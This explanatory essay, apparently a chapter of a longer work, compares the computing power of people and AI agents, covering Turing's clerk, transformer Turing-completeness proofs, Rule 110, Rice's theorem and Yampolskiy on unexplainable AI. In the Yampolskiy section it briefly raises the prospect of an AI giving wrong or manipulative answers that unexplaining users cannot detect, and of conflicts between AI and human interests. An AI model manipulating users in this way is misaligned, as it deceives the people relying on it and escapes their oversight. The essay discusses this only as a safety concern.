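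If the analysis is right, a Turing machine can do whatever the clerk can do. Premise 1 needs the converse, that the clerk can do whatever a Turing machine can do. This is much easier to establish, as tracing the adding machine by hand showed. Some universal machines have fewer than thirty rules, so the clerk's whole rule book could fit on a postcard, with everything else on the tape.

Turing also gave a version of the argument that does not rely on states of mind. Suppose the clerk does one step at a sitting, writes a "note of instructions" explaining how to continue, then leaves and forgets the work. The note must be enough for the clerk to carry out the next step and write the next note, so the paper holds everything about the progress of the calculation. Anyone who could read the note could therefore take over, though Turing does not say this, and a calculation could outlast the person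 who began it. The "enough time" in premise 1 then does not require an impossibly long life, but the claim becomes one about a succession of people rather than a single person.

The American logician Emil Post independently developed almost the same model in the same year. In his version, a worker faces a row of boxes and can only mark a box, erase a mark, move one box left or right, and check whether a box is marked. Post wanted the model to have "psychological fidelity" as well as logical power. He thought the claim that such a worker can carry out any definite procedure was a hypothesis about human abilities, and that calling it a definition would hide its need for "continual verification".

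Some cognitive scientists think the brain has something like a Turing machine's tape. *The Demise of the Synapse As the Locus of Memory* endorses Gallistel and King's argument that the brain must have the architecture of a universal machine, including a memory in which it can store symbols and later recover them. This argument concerns how the brain's memory works, and a brain with such a memory would still have finite storage.

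### Slips and checking

Turing's clerk never makes a mistake, but real people do. If a careful person made one slip in every 1,000 steps, and slips occurred independently, the chance of getting 10,000 steps right in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. Half of all runs would have gone wrong by step 693. An early slip is also likely to spoil everything after it, because each step starts from the result of the previous one. Ten thousand steps is not many, given that the chess engine in the previous section examined that many positions in a hundredth of a second.

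Checking makes errors much less likely. If three people carry out every step and go with the majority, a step goes wrong only when at least two of them slip, which happens about three times in a million. A run of 10,000 steps then succeeds 97 per cent of the time, but takes three times the work. With five people, only about one run in 10,000 fails.

Someone working alone can do nearly as well. The person divides the run into 100 blocks of 100 steps, works through each block twice from the same starting point, and repeats both copies if they differ. Both copies of a block are free of slips 82 per cent of the time, so the whole calculation takes about 24,400 steps, plus the comparing. The person could still make the same mistake in both copies, for example by misreading a rule. Neither method protects against errors that everyone shares.

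So premise 1 is only roughly true of people unless they check their work. Checking adds a modest amount of extra work, because the number of checkers needed for each step grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run. Accountants have checked their work this way for centuries, entering every transaction twice so that the totals differ if someone makes a mistake.

### Running a program in the head

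John von Neumann, one of the designers of the modern computer, asked in a book published in 1958 how a brain could carry out a long chain of steps without its own noise ruining the result. Zylberberg, Dehaene and colleagues propose an answer in *The human Turing machine* (2011). They accept that most of the brain looks nothing like a Turing machine, since billions of neurons work at once and respond by degrees. But conscious, deliberate reasoning is slow and proceeds roughly one step at a time, and they think this is what Turing observed in himself.

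In their account, each step is a "production", a rule with a condition and an action, much like one line of a Turing machine's table. Working memory serves as the tape. Many productions compete at once, and each is represented by a group of neurons whose activity rises as evidence for it builds up. When one group reaches a threshold, it suppresses the others, and its production moves an eye or a hand or changes what is in working memory. The next competition starts from the changed memory. The threshold is their answer to von Neumann. The signals within a step are noisy and graded, but the outcome is all or nothing, so small errors do not carry over to the next step, although a large enough error still selects the wrong production.

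Each step takes about 100 to 250 milliseconds, so 10,000 steps would take about 17 to 42 minutes, if anyone could do them all without losing track.

Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which people do two simple tasks in quick succession. Even when the tasks use different senses and different hands, the second response comes late, as though it had to wait for the first decision to finish. Recordings from monkeys also show successive operations in the brain. The animals had to trace a curve to a coloured marker and then find a disc of the same colour. Activity in the visual cortex reflected the tracing about 192 milliseconds after the picture appeared, and the search after about 435 milliseconds.

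Zylberberg and colleagues call the brain's system only "approximately equivalent" to a Turing machine. People asked to add 2 to a number and then compare the result with 5 seem to begin comparing before they have finished adding, so the steps overlap. Zylberberg and colleagues also leave open whether the brain can run programs nested inside other programs. Their 2011 account is a framework, not a working model. *A neuronal device for the control of multi-step computations* (Zylberberg, Paz and colleagues, 2013) gives a more detailed design, a network of model neurons based on Turing's paper-and-pencil machine, and examines how such circuits might assign a value to a variable.

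In *Reasoning with programs in replay*, Veselic, Mohsen and colleagues (2025) asked 29 volunteers to execute programs mentally. The volunteers first spent two days learning a map of twelve objects, each standing for an operation on a cartoon face. Some operations changed a feature, such as swapping a crown for a fedora. Others were branches, where the next object depended on one of the face's current features. On the third day, the volunteers saw a starting object and a face, and had up to 20 seconds to work out where the program ended and what the face then looked like. The programs were new to them, and they got no feedback as they went along.

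The volunteers did better than chance on every kind of question. Accuracy fell and thinking time rose as the programs got longer, as expected if people were going through the steps. Brain recordings showed representations of the objects on the correct path reactivating in rapid sequence, about 80 milliseconds apart, and only on trials where the volunteer went on to answer correctly. A Turing machine also changes data and uses it to choose the next instruction, so the experiment supports the idea that people can run unfamiliar programs. But these programs had three or four steps and errors were already increasing at that length, so people working without paper have very little memory to serve as the machine's tape.

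The comparison between dogs and people depends partly on whether other animals can do this at all. In *Symbols and mental programs*, Dehaene, Al Roumi and colleagues hypothesize that humans are unusual in having several internal languages, including ones for shapes, music and mathematics, in which they combine a few symbols into nested programs.

### The Lucas-Penrose argument

The argument so far has been that people can do at least as much as a Turing machine. In *Minds, Machines and Gödel* (1961), the philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that they can do more, writing that Gödel's theorem seemed to him to prove that minds "cannot be explained as machines". Penrose developed his own version of this argument in the 1980s and 1990s.

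Kurt Gödel's theorem, published in 1931, concerns formal systems, which are sets of axioms and rules from which a machine could print out theorems one after another. For any such system F that covers basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement about whole numbers, G, that is true exactly when F does not prove it. If F did prove G, then G would be false. F could also prove that G is false, because it can verify that the proof of G exists, and so F would contradict itself. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and G is true. Lucas argued that a person can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while F cannot prove it. He concluded that the person can do something F can't, and that the same would hold for any other machine proposed as a model of the mind.

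In his version, quoted in Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument*, Penrose supposes that some system F captures all of a person's mathematical reasoning. The person knows that this reasoning is sound, meaning that it leads only to truths, so F must be sound. F′, which is F with the added assumption that the person is F, must then be sound too. The person can therefore conclude that the Gödel statement of F′ is true. But F′ cannot prove that statement, even though F′ was supposed to include everything the person could work out under the assumption. Penrose concludes that no such F exists.

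Most logicians reject both versions, mainly because they assume the person knows that F is consistent. Without that knowledge, Gödel's reasoning shows only that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, and F can usually prove that too. Nobody knows that a system as complicated as a human mind is consistent, and experts have been wrong even about short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years building a logical foundation for arithmetic and believed it was sound until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in it in 1902.

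A person could also be a machine without being able to tell which one. A full description of a brain's connections would be far too long for anyone to read, let alone check for contradictions. Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas did. In a 1951 lecture, he said that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve, but he did not claim that his theorem decided between the two.

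Penrose's version seems to avoid this difficulty because it only supposes that the person is F, but it still relies on the person knowing that their own reasoning is sound. The philosopher David Chalmers pointed out in 1995 that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not the reasoner is a machine. Penrose's contradiction may therefore be evidence against this assumption rather than against mechanism.

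The same kind of trick works on people. Consider the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and nobody concludes that other people have powers of reasoning that Lucas lacked. Turing (1950) had answered an earlier form of the objection in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He granted that every particular machine has questions it cannot answer, but noted that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that people often give wrong answers too.

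*A Note on the Lucas Argument*, a short journal piece, calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse". Lucas maintained to the end that most of his critics were refuting arguments he had never made. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, one consequence if Lucas were right is that no one could build a machine with all the cognitive abilities of a human. Premise 1 would still hold, because a mind that could do more than a Turing machine could also do everything a Turing machine does.

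Another objection to computational accounts of the mind is based on the brain's complexity rather than on logic. Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith argue that AGI is impossible because nobody can build a mathematical model that predicts the behavior of such a complex system. Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, replies that they have at most shown this to be impossible with today's mathematics, and that an AGI would not need to copy a brain anyway. He thinks it is still an open research question how much of cognition a Turing machine could carry out. The answer affects whether an AGI could simulate every part of a person, including moods and perceptions, but not whether a person can work through a program.

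### Written-out reasoning as a tape

A transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs one more token. It has a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all positions in the text at once and uses attention to combine information across them. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, compare a single pass through these layers to a circuit of limited depth. The depth is the same however hard the question is, so a model that has to answer in a single pass cannot solve problems that need many steps in sequence.

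Chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, removes this limit. The model adds each new token to the text and reads it on the next pass, so the text stores intermediate results and the number of passes can grow with the problem.

The tokens can even record a Turing machine's steps one by one, as Brösamle and Eckstein (2026), in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, show. Each such token gives the machine's new state, the symbol it has written, and the direction in which it has moved. For the adding machine in the first section, started on 1011, the record would be:

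seek 1 right; seek 0 right; seek 1 right; seek 1 right; carry blank left; carry 0 left; carry 0 left; halt 1 stay.

This log records changes rather than the tape's current contents, so the transformer has to reconstruct what it needs. To produce the seventh entry, it takes the current state, "carry", from the sixth. The head started on the first cell and has moved right four times and left twice, so it is now on the third cell. The third entry was the last to write to that cell, and it wrote a 1. A machine in "carry" that reads a 1 writes a 0 and moves left, so that is the seventh entry. Attention is well suited to this kind of retrieval because it can pick out one earlier token by its position or content.

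The log grows with every step, even if the machine keeps using the same few cells. In a variant that Brösamle and Eckstein also analyse, the model periodically stops, writes a summary of the current state of the tape, and continues from the summary alone. The amount of text it has to read at once then depends on how much tape the machine uses rather than how long it runs.

### One fixed system or a family of models

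In 2019, Jorge Pérez and colleagues published the best-known early proof that transformers are Turing-complete. They assumed that the network could calculate with unlimited precision, and that each new token could draw on the whole input and everything written since. Later proofs required less precision, usually a number of digits that grows slowly with the length of the text. Real models meet neither assumption, because they store numbers in a fixed number of bits, often 16, and can read only a limited stretch of text at one time, called the context window.

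Cui and colleagues object that most of these proofs use a different transformer for each input length instead of a single model. Longer inputs require a transformer with a longer window or more precise numbers, as if a longer sum required a clerk with a bigger brain and not just more paper. Cui and colleagues call this the scaling-family setting and contrast it with a fixed system, in which the network, its precision and its window stay the same for every input.

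Circuit theory has long distinguished a family of devices that together handle every input length from a single universal device. A circuit has a fixed number of input wires, so computer scientists study families with one circuit for each length. If the circuits in a family need have nothing in common, the family can "solve" the halting problem. With all Turing machines numbered, the circuit for inputs of length n just outputs whether machine n halts. Each of these circuits exists, but there is no general way to tell which circuit is the right one for a given n. The transformer proofs also describe a family, but they are stricter because they give a recipe for building every member.

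A fixed network can still work on a long input if something else chooses the tokens in its window at each step. Cui and colleagues call this part the context manager and found that it affects the whole system's computing power more than the network does.

| How the system handles text beyond the window | Memory available | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| The model replaces old text with a summary that fits in the window | Constant | No more than a finite automaton |
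| The model adds one token to the end of the text at each step, and the window moves on by one | Proportional to the input | Any computation that a Turing machine can do in that much memory |
| As above, but the model can add two tokens at a step | Unlimited | Turing-complete |
| The model reads from and writes to an outside memory | Unlimited | Turing-complete |

The result about summaries follows from the first section's argument about matching brackets, with summaries in place of the automaton's states. A system of this kind cannot check whether two arbitrarily long strings are identical, or whether a sum of arbitrarily long binary numbers is correct. The number of possible summaries is finite but enormous. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a window of a million tokens can hold 10 to the power of 5 million different texts. A user might never encounter this theoretical limit, and would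 be much more likely to notice a bad summary.

In the second row of the table, the system treats the text as a queue. The window covers the first few tokens, and at each step the model adds one token to the back and the system removes the one at the front. The queue never grows, but the system can cycle through it as many times as necessary, and a two-token window is enough to reach the full power listed. If the model can add two tokens at a time, the queue can grow without limit and the system becomes Turing-complete, as the computer scientist Dale Schuurmans and his colleagues proved in 2024.

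Several coding assistants, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, have a command that replaces earlier text with a summary. That command alone would put them in the top row, but they can also write files and run programs. Cui and colleagues note that a system that can run Python is Turing-complete whatever the network does, because Python is. Because we can learn nothing about the model from such a system, they restrict their results to context managers that can only do simple things, such as moving tokens.

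### Longer windows

Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, show that a transformer needs only a longer context window to handle longer inputs, with the same numerical precision and number of parameters. Their proof uses another of Post's ideas, a machine that removes symbols from the front of a queue and adds symbols at the back. The oldest token in the window is the front of the queue, and the newest is the back. With a window of a given length, such a transformer can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine can solve with about that much tape.

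Earlier proofs needed a window as long as the whole calculation. The difference can be very large, because many puzzles take an enormous number of moves but need little memory beyond the current position. The smaller window makes the simulation slower, since the transformer may have to cycle through the whole queue to simulate one step of the machine. A machine that used 1,000 cells for a million steps would need a window on the order of a thousand tokens, but the transformer might write about a billion tokens to simulate it.

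Li and Wang's title says "Turing complete", whereas Cui and colleagues class the result with the scaling families because the window grows. They disagree about whether the window is part of the machine or part of its tape. There is a good case for calling it tape here, because the parameters stay the same except for the part that encodes how far apart tokens are, which changes according to an explicit formula. Li and Wang also apply the proof to a universal Turing machine and get one fixed set of parameters that can run any program written in the prompt. Lengthening the window is therefore much closer to adding tape than to building a bigger machine. However, someone still has to adjust the formula for each new length, and no deployed model's window grows by itself when a calculation needs more room.

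The family of transformers in Brösamle and Eckstein's proofs has to grow in a different way. These transformers use standard attention and low precision, and their depth and width increase slowly, with the logarithm of the number of steps. Going from a million steps to a trillion would roughly double both. Brösamle and Eckstein calculate that a common 16-bit number format would be precise enough for texts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. At any length a real computer could reach, network size rather than arithmetic precision is therefore the obstacle in their construction.

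### Agents with memory and tools

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, September 2026) proved that no single fixed transformer with finite precision is Turing-complete, even if it can write out unlimited reasoning. Such a model cannot correctly add arbitrarily many ones. The sums 1+1, 1+1+1 and so on all have different answers, so the model must keep track of how many times "+1" appears. But with limited precision, the signals that mark a token's position eventually repeat, and the weight that attention gives to some tokens rounds down to zero. Beyond some length, the model can no longer tell different sums apart.

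Unlimited precision would not remove all of a transformer's limits. Qiao and colleagues show that changing one earlier token in a text of length n can alter the network's final output by at most a constant times (ln n)^(L−1)/n, where L is the number of layers. For a two-layer network, this bound shrinks by a factor of 500 between a thousand tokens and a million. In arithmetic, however, changing one digit can change the answer no matter how long the expression is, so a fixed transformer cannot always prefer the right next token by a definite margin. The result is weaker if no margin is required. A network whose parameters come from a random training process then has zero probability of doing arithmetic correctly at every length, provided that the number of different ways it may write out its reasoning is limited. It is still unknown whether an infinitely precise transformer could be Turing-complete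 without any such conditions.

The same group proved that an agent can simulate any Turing machine, which the lone transformer can't. The agent has a memory and two transformers, one that selects the next action and one that carries it out, although a single network with different prompts can fill both roles. A few simple tools copy text between the memory and the networks and check whether the work has finished. On each cycle, the agent carries out one step of a Turing machine and writes the result to memory. The transformers have finite precision, and each writes only a short text at a time. However, the transformer that selects actions takes the whole memory as input, so the proof assumes a network that can accept text of any length, whereas the last two systems in the table above need only a fixed window. The tools are the same for every Turing machine, which answers the concern that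 they, rather than the transformers, might be performing the computation.

Qiao and colleagues also compared the two arrangements on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. The single model could write out its reasoning but had to answer in a single response. In the agent, a model chose which operation to do next, a tool fetched the two numbers, the model calculated the result, and another tool put it back into the expression. They tested three open models, all at least a year old by then. On expressions with 30 operators, the agent was 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate, depending on the model.

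With GLM-4.5-air, the agent raised accuracy over all the expressions from the single model's 72.92 per cent to 83.38 per cent. Mathematical errors fell from 341 to 126, but answers that were cut off or in the wrong format rose from 11 to 90. On short expressions the agent sometimes did no better than the single model, or even worse, because it had more separate steps and one wrong step was enough to spoil the answer. Turing completeness does not make an agent reliable, any more than it does a human clerk, because small error rates add up over many steps. An expression with 30 operators takes the agent about 60 decisions and calculations, and if each were right 99.5 per cent of the time, only 74 per cent of the final answers would be correct.

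### What the parity covers

People and language models become Turing-complete in the same way. A brain or a network with fixed parameters is a finite controller that takes in a limited number of symbols at once and follows a limited number of rules. It becomes Turing-complete only when it can write to an external memory and later read what it wrote. An agent's memory closely resembles Turing's note of instructions, since both let the controller forget everything between steps. Hassabis calls brains and AI models "approximate Turing Machines", and they are approximate mostly because they lack a Turing machine's memory and make errors.

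This supports premises 1 and 2 in the form the five-step argument needs. Given paper, storage and enough checking, humans and AI agents can in principle compute the same functions. Premise 2 does not depend on AGI being built from transformers, because any program on an ordinary computer stays within what a Turing machine can do, and a few simple tools are enough to bring it up to that level. Turing completeness is a low requirement, however, since even very simple systems meet it, such as Rule 110, a one-line rule for updating a row of black and white cells.

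The proofs also don't establish what trained networks do, because they use parameters chosen by hand, and nothing guarantees that training would find them. In 2023, Schuurmans tried to address part of this problem by testing an existing language model connected to an outside memory. He used a universal Turing machine with 15 states and two symbols, and the model correctly handled all 30 combinations of state and symbol. As Cui and colleagues point out, this is experimental evidence about one model, not a proof of how transformers carry out the steps. It is still the closest anyone has come to showing that a real model can do the clerk's job.

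Following someone else's rules is also different from having learned a method. Most people could have followed instructions for long multiplication before they learned it at school, but could not have worked out the method themselves. Brösamle and Eckstein studied this difference by training small transformers to imitate a standard search procedure on Sudoku puzzles. Models that regularly summarised their progress reliably solved very hard puzzles, while models of the same size that worked from the whole record failed once it passed a certain length. Making the latter models larger helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. Brösamle and Eckstein warn that their proofs still overestimate what transformers learn, because transformers are hard to train even on some tasks that a finite automaton can do.

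## What Turing completeness alone does not provide

People and AI agents share Turing completeness with many other systems, including some that people would not try to talk to. Turing completeness also limits prediction, because no general method can determine what every Turing-complete system will do.

### Rule 110

Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all update at the same time according to a fixed rule. Each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its next colour depends on its current colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a table with eight entries specifies the whole rule.

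| Left, centre and right cells now | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre cell next | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The bottom row, read as the binary number 01101110, is 110, which gives the rule its name. In words, a white cell turns black if the cell to its right is black, and a black cell turns white if both its neighbours are black. All other cells stay as they are. The first steps from a single black cell look like this, with dots for white cells to the left of the pattern:

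| Step | Row |
|---|---|
| 0 | `· · · · · · · 1` |
| 1 | `· · · · · · 1 1` |
| 2 | `· · · · · 1 1 1` |
| 3 | `· · · · 1 1 0 1` |
| 4 | `· · · 1 1 1 1 1` |
| 5 | `· · 1 1 0 0 0 1` |
| 6 | `· 1 1 1 0 0 1 1` |
| 7 | `1 1 0 1 0 1 1 1` |

At step 3, for example, the middle of three black cells turns white because both its neighbours are black. The mathematician Lawrence Gray reports in *A Mathematician Looks at Wolfram's New Kind of Science* that this run stays complicated for 2,780 steps and then settles into a predictable pattern.

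Other starting rows lead to much more. According to MathWorld's *Rule 110*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram suspected in 1985 that the rule was universal, and his assistant Matthew Cook found the main elements of a proof in 1994. Cook published the full proof in 2004, in *Universality in Elementary Cellular Automata*. To run a program on Rule 110, someone has to write it into the starting row. In *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation* (Cook, 2009), that row has a central pattern, with one repeating pattern filling the space to its left and another filling the space to its right. Together, the three patterns encode a Turing machine and its tape. Small shapes then drift across the background, and their collisions carry out the calculation.

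Critics once objected that such a simulation would be exponentially slow, but later work reduced the slowdown to a polynomial. Another possible weakness is the work of translating a problem into coloured cells and reading the answer back out. If the translation were as hard as the problem, the translator would effectively be solving it. In *Self-replication and Computational Universality*, Cotler, Hongler and Hudcová (2025) proved that for Rule 110 the translation also takes only polynomial time.

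In principle, Rule 110 can run any program a laptop can, given a long enough row, but nobody can converse with it. Flipping a few cells would change how the row develops, but the new pattern would not be a reply. If an engineer encoded a chatbot in the starting row, people could talk to the chatbot, but everything that made it worth talking to would have come from the engineer's program. Gray describes a similar objection by the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who asked where nature would find the software to make Rule 110 act like Einstein.

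### Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence

Wolfram thinks Rule 110 is typical. In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), he proposed that an "overwhelming fraction" of systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple are universal. Under his broader Principle of Computational Equivalence, every process, natural or artificial, is a computation, and nearly all processes that are not obviously simple reach the same, highest possible level of sophistication. He concludes that in computation, "or intelligence", people are no more sophisticated than many simple programs and natural systems.

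In *Alien Intelligence and the Concept of Technology* (2022), Wolfram imagines a spacecraft arriving at a planet covered in swirling patterns like Jupiter's Great Red Spot. It sends down probes and the patterns change in response, which begins a sort of exchange. Back on Earth, the craft sends out a radio signal and perhaps gets an automatic response from a phone mast. Both exchanges are physical processes, and if Wolfram's principle of computational equivalence is right, the fluid's computation is as sophisticated as that of all the brains and machines on Earth. Wolfram is willing to call both the fluid and the weather alien intelligences. But he sees no obvious way to attribute purposes or intentions to them, and he suspects that they work too differently from human minds for people to communicate with them. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky denied that storms are intelligent, for a different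 reason discussed in "Whether different minds would share concepts".

In a question-and-answer session in November 2025, Wolfram applied the same reasoning to AI. He thinks that if someone scrambled the weights of a trained neural network (the numbers that determine how strongly its units affect one another), it would still compute something as sophisticated as before, but that people could make no sense of it, because scrambling would undo the training that had brought it into line with human ways of thinking. On his account, people can understand a mind because it resembles theirs, and its computing power has little to do with whether they can.

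The scrambled network is a problem for premise 4, the step from simulating a mind to understanding it. A person with enough paper could simulate either network, and the arithmetic would take equally long. If simulation were enough for understanding, the person would understand both equally well.

Wolfram also distinguishes explaining a process by its mechanism from explaining it by its purpose. We can explain briefly that a cat grabs a mouse because it wants to eat it, whereas an account of the electrical activity in the cat's brain would be enormously long. Simulating an AGI would show people only the mechanism. To explain its behaviour as briefly, they would also have to recognise what it was trying to do.

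Wolfram's *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025) describes brains as doing something narrower than computation in general, which is turning large amounts of sensory data into a small number of decisions. They do this by finding regularities that let them skip most of the computational steps, and language packages some of the results in a form that another brain can use. Two minds could in principle send each other whole programs instead of sentences. But the recipient would generally have to run a program to find out what it meant, and Wolfram thinks this is beyond anything that works like a brain.

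### Objections to the principle

The principle is a conjecture. Wolfram introduces it as "a bold hypothesis" in Wolfram Science's *The Principle of Computational Equivalence* and accepts that some part of it could be wrong. Gray complained that Wolfram's book never states the principle definitively, so he had to piece it together from scattered phrases, and that the book hardly defines "obviously simple". He also found little hard evidence for the principle. Cook's proof of universality covers Rule 110 and close relatives, and Gray thought it "just barely works". Wolfram believes that another automaton, Rule 30, is also universal, which Gray called "sheer wishful thinking".

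There may also be more than one top level of computational power. A universal Turing machine has a single head, so it can simulate only a growing part of an infinite row of cells, and it falls further behind with time. Some automata can simulate every other automaton of the same dimension in full, using a block of cells to represent each cell of the original. Cotler and colleagues proved that this ability is strictly stronger than being able to run any Turing machine. Gray thinks Rule 110 probably lacks it. The weaker systems can still compute all the same functions eventually, but a brain has billions of cells working at once and has to respond in time.

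Noise is a more serious problem for the claim about weather. Gray notes that in most of the known automata of the stronger kind, changing one cell at random is often enough to ruin an elaborate construction. The mathematician Peter Gács proved that a universal automaton can withstand sparse random errors, but his one-dimensional example is extremely complicated and the proof takes more than 200 pages. The atmosphere is full of random disturbances, so even if air could in principle host a long computation, an actual storm may never carry one out reliably.

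Aaronson's *Book Review*, a 2002 assessment of Wolfram's book, was less hostile to the principle itself, which seemed to him to express what theoretical computer scientists already believed. But he pointed out that proofs of universality for very simple systems depend on a complicated encoding of the input. A storm comes with no such encoding, and nobody knows how to write a program into one.

Even if the principle is true, a system that can compute something is not necessarily organised to learn or speak. Consider a learning program that tries random programs, with longer and longer time limits, and keeps whichever fits its data best. In time it would find any computable pattern, but finding one particular program of 1,000 bits would take about 10³⁰¹ guesses on average. This program and a child learning to talk are both universal learners in theory, but only the child will learn to talk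 in practice. This argument does not depend on Wolfram's claim about the weather, because Rule 110 is enough to show that a system can be Turing-complete without being organised to learn or speak.

### Rice's theorem

Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only general way to find out what it will do is to run it step by step. The halting problem leads to a related limit on prediction. As the first section showed, no program can determine, for every machine and input, whether the machine will halt. In 1953 the logician Henry Gordon Rice published a proof that the same is true of almost every other question about what programs do.

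Rice's theorem concerns a program's behaviour, meaning what it outputs for each possible input. A property of behaviour is non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. For any such property, no procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine correctly whether that program has it. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever give a false answer to a sum. The theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's text, such as whether it is more than 1,000 lines long, which is easy to check.

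The proof turns any such checker into a solution to the halting problem. Suppose that a program C could always tell whether a program replies "hello" to every input. Take any machine M and any input x, and write a new program, T, that does the following whatever anyone types:

1. Run M on x and ignore the result.
2. If M halts, reply "hello".

If M halts on x, T replies "hello" to every input. If M runs for ever, T never reaches its second instruction and never replies. We can write T without knowing whether M halts. But C would have to classify T correctly, and its verdict would reveal whether M halts on x. We could therefore use C to solve the halting problem for every machine and every input, which is impossible, so C cannot exist.

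The same construction works for other properties. The second instruction changes from "reply 'hello'" to "do whatever G does", where G is some program that has the property. This works only if a program that never replies lacks the property. If silent programs have it, as they do with "never outputs a threat", the proof uses the opposite property instead, since reversing the answers of a checker for one gives a checker for the other.

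The first instruction in T works only because T can run any machine. Finite automata can't do this, and a program can always answer questions about them, such as whether an automaton accepts every input. So the ability to simulate any machine, which premise 3 depends on, also rules out a general method of prediction. Neither an AGI nor a person with unlimited paper would have a general procedure for predicting what the other would eventually write.

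### Yampolskiy on unexplainable AI

Roman Yampolskiy, who denies that humans are general intelligences, also argues that people will never fully understand advanced AI. *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2019) claims that advanced AI is both unexplainable and incomprehensible, though it does not use Rice's theorem. An AI system is unexplainable if, for some of its decisions, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. It is incomprehensible if, for some of its decisions, no human could completely understand any completely accurate explanation.

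Yampolskiy's example for the first claim is a neural network that approves or refuses mortgages based on 100 facts about the applicant. A full explanation would list all 100 facts and all the network's weights, which would be useless to the applicant. A short explanation might mention the two most important facts, but it would be inaccurate because the other 98 also contributed. Yampolskiy compares this to lossless compression. A useful explanation has to be shorter than the model while keeping everything relevant to the decision, and no method can shorten every string of data without losing something. An AI could limit itself to decisions it can explain, but it would then sometimes have to reject the best one.

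For the second claim, Yampolskiy treats an ideal explanation as a proof that the decision was correct. A chess program could justify sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. But proofs can be too long for anyone to check, and by Gödel's theorem some true statements have no proof in a given system. People's mental capacities are also narrow; short-term memory, for example, holds about seven items. Yampolskiy accepts that with infinite time humans and superintelligent machines would belong to the same class of automata, but considers this irrelevant in practice. He therefore accepts premise 3 but rejects premise 5, which concerns the resources needed for simulation.

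He also sees a safety risk, because people who got used to accepting an AI's answers without explanation would not be able to tell when it began to give wrong or manipulative ones. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) repeats his definitions and quotes computer scientist Bill Hibbard's warning that if people cannot understand such systems' thoughts, they will be unable to sort out the effects of conflicts between the systems' interests and human interests.

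The compression argument shows that some strings have no shorter description, but the reasons for a particular decision need not be among them, so it proves less than Yampolskiy needs. Suppose that an applicant's debts are so large that the network would refuse the loan whatever the other 98 facts were. An explanation that mentioned only debt and income would then be both short and completely accurate. In a borderline case, where every fact affects the outcome, there may be no such explanation.

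The appeal to Gödel is even weaker, because when a program reaches a decision, the record of its steps, however long, is a finite proof that it did so. The claim that the decision was the best one might lack a proof, but then the AI could not prove it either. Yampolskiy himself says that his translation of decisions into mathematical conjectures need not preserve their meaning.

His standard of complete accuracy would also rule out most explanations between people. He notes that people cannot say how they recognise a face, and takes this as evidence that every sufficiently complex mind is partly unexplainable. If so, people normally explain themselves only in part and still understand one another well enough. His argument is strongest where a partial explanation would not be enough, as when someone has to be certain that a powerful system has no harmful plans.

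### How far the limits reach

Rice's theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but people can still understand particular ones. For example, a person can prove that the adding machine in the first section halts within 2n + 2 steps. Even for a universal system, most instances of a hard-looking question may be easy. In his review, Aaronson considered whether Rule 110, running on a row of limited length, could have reached a given final row in a certain number of steps from a starting row with some easily checked feature. He proved that an efficient program can answer this for all but a small fraction of final rows. Each starting row leads to exactly one final row, so a final row has one possible starting row on average, and the program can usually trace every possibility backwards.

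Real systems are also finite, whereas the theorem assumes unlimited memory. A machine that has run for more steps than it has possible states must have repeated a state, and it will then loop forever. In principle, someone could therefore find out whether a laptop will ever finish a calculation by waiting long enough, but even a laptop has far too many possible states for this to be practical. A more useful question is what a system will do within the next hour. Running a copy for an hour answers that for one input, but not for all the inputs the system might receive.

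Programmers can also write programs so that others can predict them. If every loop in a program has a fixed maximum number of repetitions, the program always halts. In the 1990s George Necula and Peter Lee developed proof-carrying code, in which a program comes with a proof that, for example, it never reads memory it isn't allowed to read. The recipient needs only a small program to check the proof. This is consistent with Rice's theorem because the checker may reject safe programs that come without a proof, and because the supplier does the harder work of finding the proof. "Communication without a shared language" covers the broader theory of checking a stronger party's work in this way.

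Proofs are harder to use with today's AI systems because training, not a programmer, sets a neural network's weights. A property must also be defined exactly before anyone can prove it, and "gives honest advice" has no exact definition, unlike "reads only its own memory". Proofs may therefore cover some of an AGI's software behaviour long before they cover what people most want to know about it.

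People can talk with their friends even though they cannot predict what those friends will say next. If they could, they would have little reason to ask them anything. The limits on prediction matter mainly to someone who wants a guarantee about everything a system will ever do.

### What conversation also requires

A Turing-complete system may not even allow its own parts to communicate. Cotler and colleagues designed an automaton to prove that a Turing-complete system need not support patterns that copy themselves. It has moving heads, each of which can work like the head of a Turing machine. Each head marks the cells it leaves, and a head halts when it comes close to another head or reaches another's marks. A single head can run any program, so the automaton is Turing-complete, but no head can pass information to another.

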